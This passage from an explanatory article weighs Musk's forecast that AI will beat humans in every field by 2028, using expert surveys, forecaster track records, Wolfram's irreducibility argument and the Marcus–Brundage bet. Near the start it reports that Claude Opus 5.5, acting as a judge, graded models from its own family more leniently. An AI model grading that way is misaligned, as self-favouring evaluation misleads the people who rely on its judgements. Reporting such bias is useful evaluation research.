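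People learn these fields from opinions too, through teachers, editors and reviewers. Blind comparisons can show which work experts prefer, but such judgements are less reliable than a proof checker. When You and colleagues reviewed 168 of Astra's attempts by hand, they found nine that had been wrongly marked as failures, and correcting them raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5, as a judge, was more lenient towards models from its own family. In physics, correct numerical answers at least limit such errors. Where experts disagree about what good work is, there may be no clear answer to whether AI beats humans, however capable it becomes.

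### Wolfram's limit on prediction

Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues that AI can never solve all of science because of "computational irreducibility". Scientists often want a shortcut, such as a formula that gives a planet's position next year without following it day by day. Wolfram thinks many natural processes have no complete shortcut, because each is in effect a computation as sophisticated as any that a person or machine could use to predict it. The only way to learn the outcome is then to work through every step.

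Wolfram's standard example is a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next colour from those of its neighbours. Some rules produce patterns so complicated that he sees no way to find a later row without computing every row before it. He trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton and tested whether it could continue new ones. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the details wrong where it was complicated.

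That network had only about 800,000 adjustable values, and it had to predict the pattern without running the rule. The AI agents of 2026 can write a program that runs the rule. Wolfram accepts that this would give the right answer, but with a lot of computation. His deeper argument doesn't depend on the experiment, because if a process has no shortcut, a better model won't find one.

But the limit also applies to people, as Wolfram says. A meteorologist can't skip the steps of an irreducible storm any more than an AI can, so the limit gives neither an advantage. Wolfram also holds that every such process contains "pockets" of regularity, where shortcuts exist, and that scientists mostly work in these. He expects AI to help find some of them. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will answer every scientific question, but Musk predicted only that AI would do better than people.

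## What other forecasters expect by 2028

Most forecasters expect AI to overtake specialists later than Musk does, but some now give dates close to his. In November 2026, one group of forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The survey's date is later partly because it asked about something close to full replacement.

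### The survey Musk answered in 2017

In June 2017, Musk gave the dates 2030 to 2040 in response to a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey received answers from 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents estimated either the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, or its chance of happening by certain years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

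The research project AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

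The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed until 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over two rounds. It is now near the end of the range Musk gave in 2017.

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 round until September 2026, and the answers predate all the models released in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a response rate of 10%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

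The average forecast in the 2023 round gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by the 2040s, but also a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, Musk's first deadline. High-level machine intelligence is a harder milestone than the one he probably meant.

### Why two similar questions got different answers

Respondents put the two events 56 years apart in 2024, and further apart in earlier rounds, although the events sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round, say they don't know why, but suggest several possible causes.

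Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations may have thought more about physical work. They may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

Another possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. "Every task" is easy to read as "a typical task", but someone who has just thought of the hardest occupation can't give a date for all occupations that is earlier than the date for that one. If this explains most of the gap, respondents gave later dates because they took "all" literally, and "all"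 is also the hardest part of Musk's forecast to meet.

Changing how a question is asked can move the forecast date by many years, even when the change should make no difference. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year by which there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

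### Forecasts from 2026

A newer but much smaller survey is closer to Musk's view. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. That means nearly half expected it by October 2028. But Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is easier than beating the best specialists. Only 5.9% thought there was already AI far better than the best experts, and 52.4% thought even AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

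The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and members of the public. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Portfolio also reports that the median expert expects far less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do.

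In another 2026 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for 2030. The groups gave fairly similar answers, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, but the superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. Few of them are likely to share Musk's timetable. Still, forecasts of AI use are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do, since people could be slow to adopt an AI that outperforms them.

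The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Musk's forecast is similar, but he expects AI to beat humans, not just match them, and two years sooner. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

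The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The boldest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI company to reach the point in 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

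In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and an even chance by 2034. That is an easier milestone than beating humans in all fields. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was probably a few years away. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he was 90% sure it would arrive within ten years.

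| Forecaster | Event | Closest reading of "beat" | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI beats all fields | better than the best specialist | end of 2027, or 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | better than the best specialist | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | an intelligence explosion yields AI better than any expert | better than the best specialist | about 20% before 2029 |
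| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | just short of better than the best specialist | by 2030 |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | roughly the typical specialist | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| Erdil | full automation | full replacement | median of 2040 |
| Survey of December 2024 | high-level machine intelligence | full replacement | 50% by 2042 |

Lifland and colleagues only recently became so confident. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise,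 but a model that failed to predict it is a weak basis for a new date. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### Who has been right so far

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He used his own March 2025 article on AGI, the forecasts he made after joining the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that August, and other groups' answers to the same questions. He found that superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

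| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
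| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

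AI researchers had also misjudged which work would take longest to automate. In the 2023 round of the survey, they expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other category. Their dates for particular fields are therefore poor evidence for or against Musk's forecast, especially in mathematics.

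Todd's comparison is limited, partly because only five of his own formal forecasts could be judged. Three fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. The misses are also closer to one repeated mistake than to several independent ones, because AI progress sped up in 2024 and many forecasters expected it to slow down again. The clearest misses were in mathematics and programming, where progress is fastest because tasks can be checked. Most forecasters, Todd included, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

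Bolder predictions have mostly been too optimistic so far. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of the "loudest" public forecasts about AI. By early September it had settled five, and only one had come true, a forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Musk, Amodei, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton had each missed one. People who make loud forecasts tend to be optimists about AI, so this record is compatible with Todd's finding that ordinary forecasters predicted progress that was too slow.

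Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists is the most instructive for a forecast about whole fields. In 2016 he said AI would make them obsolete within about five years. In Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he gives two reasons he was wrong. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, which kept radiologists in demand. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans, but most radiologists do much more. The first reason matters only for predictions that AI will fully replace the people in a field, while the second applies to any claim that AI has beaten a field because it does the field's best-known task well.

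The *AI 2027* scenario is the best comparison for Musk's forecast because it was about as bold and far more specific. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the figure to about 75% using data up to July 2026. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, which includes Musk's final deadline.

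Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen. If longer forecasts stretched by the same factor, the 15 months from Musk's forecast to the end of 2027 would become 15 to 45 months, and the event would arrive between December 2027 and June 2030. Musk's record is worse than that of company leaders in general, so the later part of the range is more likely.

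Most experts expect a later date than Musk does, but they also expected AI to progress far more slowly in mathematics than it did. Their disagreement is therefore not enough reason to dismiss his forecast, though they could still be right that 2028 is too early for every field.

### The ten challenges of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a public bet with a fairly precise test of advanced AI. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults could meet four of them, two are for experts, and four are for the most capable people alive. If AI can meet eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

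A panel of judges will decide what was feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A system may be partly tailored to a task but not built for it alone. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Challenge | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | no test of the full challenge appears to exist | plausible, not shown |
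| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text | models handle long texts, but reliability is the difficulty | probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions | models write fluently but still sometimes make things up | plausible, not shown |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small | probably met |
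| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | good results on short legal tasks | plausible, not shown |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | long projects succeed, but METR's 27-hour horizon means only half the time | not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-level books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | good imitations of up to 450 words | not met |
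| Write Oscar-level screenplays almost unaided | no comparable success | not met |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries that change a field, almost unaided | the Navier–Stokes and Unique Games proofs | arguably met |
| Turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check | a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, and a Lean version of the Unique Games proof | very probably met |

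By this count, AI has probably met three of the challenges and arguably a fourth, so Marcus's early September count of approximately none is out of date. The ninth challenge is the hardest to judge because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a great proof is a scientific discovery and how much human help to allow. The tenth has a clearer standard, since Marcus and Brundage later suggested testing AI on 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all of them.

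The two writing challenges may decide the bet. Patel, in *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview with the maker of popular mathematics videos, devotes a section to the idea that good writing needs a theory of mind, a grasp of what other people think and feel, that AI still lacks. If AI fails both challenges, it must meet all the other eight for Brundage to win. Even with a 90% chance on each of those, and independent results, his chance would be

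0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Brundage needs much better odds than that. He risks $20,000 to gain $2,000, so the bet is favourable to him only if his chance of winning is above

20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. That estimate is older than nearly all the evidence in the table, and his chances have probably improved.

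The bet could provide stronger evidence against Musk's earlier date than for it. An AI that beat the best specialists in every intellectual field would beat novelists and screenwriters, so it should easily meet all ten challenges. If AI still fails three of them at the end of 2027, it will not have beaten humans in all fields by then, though Musk's later date would still be a year away. But an AI that met eight or even all ten could still be worse than the best chemists, historians or judges at much of their work.

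### Scoring the September reply

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't happen and 0.1² = 0.01 if it does. A forecaster who gives it a 50% chance scores 0.25 either way.

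The score discourages exaggeration. Someone who is really 70% sure but announces 90% should expect an average score of

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

while an honest 70% would average 0.21.

No one can compute a Brier score for Musk's reply, because he gave no probability. If he turns out to be wrong, he would score 0.98 if "will" meant 99% and 0.36 if it meant 60%. Erdil's 20% would score 0.04 if the event he described doesn't happen before 2029 and 0.64 if it does. A single result is weak evidence of either man's skill, since good forecasters are sometimes unlucky.

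In April 2024, after Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast for 2025, the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. If Musk had accepted at even odds, that would have suggested he thought his forecast was more likely to be right than wrong.

The September reply would also need a list of fields, a standard for "beat" and judges. Marcus and Brundage's rules on judges and cost would carry over well, with the deadline moved to 31 December 2028. It would be best to ask for a separate probability for each field. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 95% chance in each of 20 fields, and it beats the best specialists in 19 of them but not in archaeology. The average score is

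(19 × 0.05² + 0.95²) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.05

which is very good. If the same forecaster had instead given 95% to the single claim that AI would beat all 20, the score would be 0.95² ≈ 0.90, close to the worst possible.
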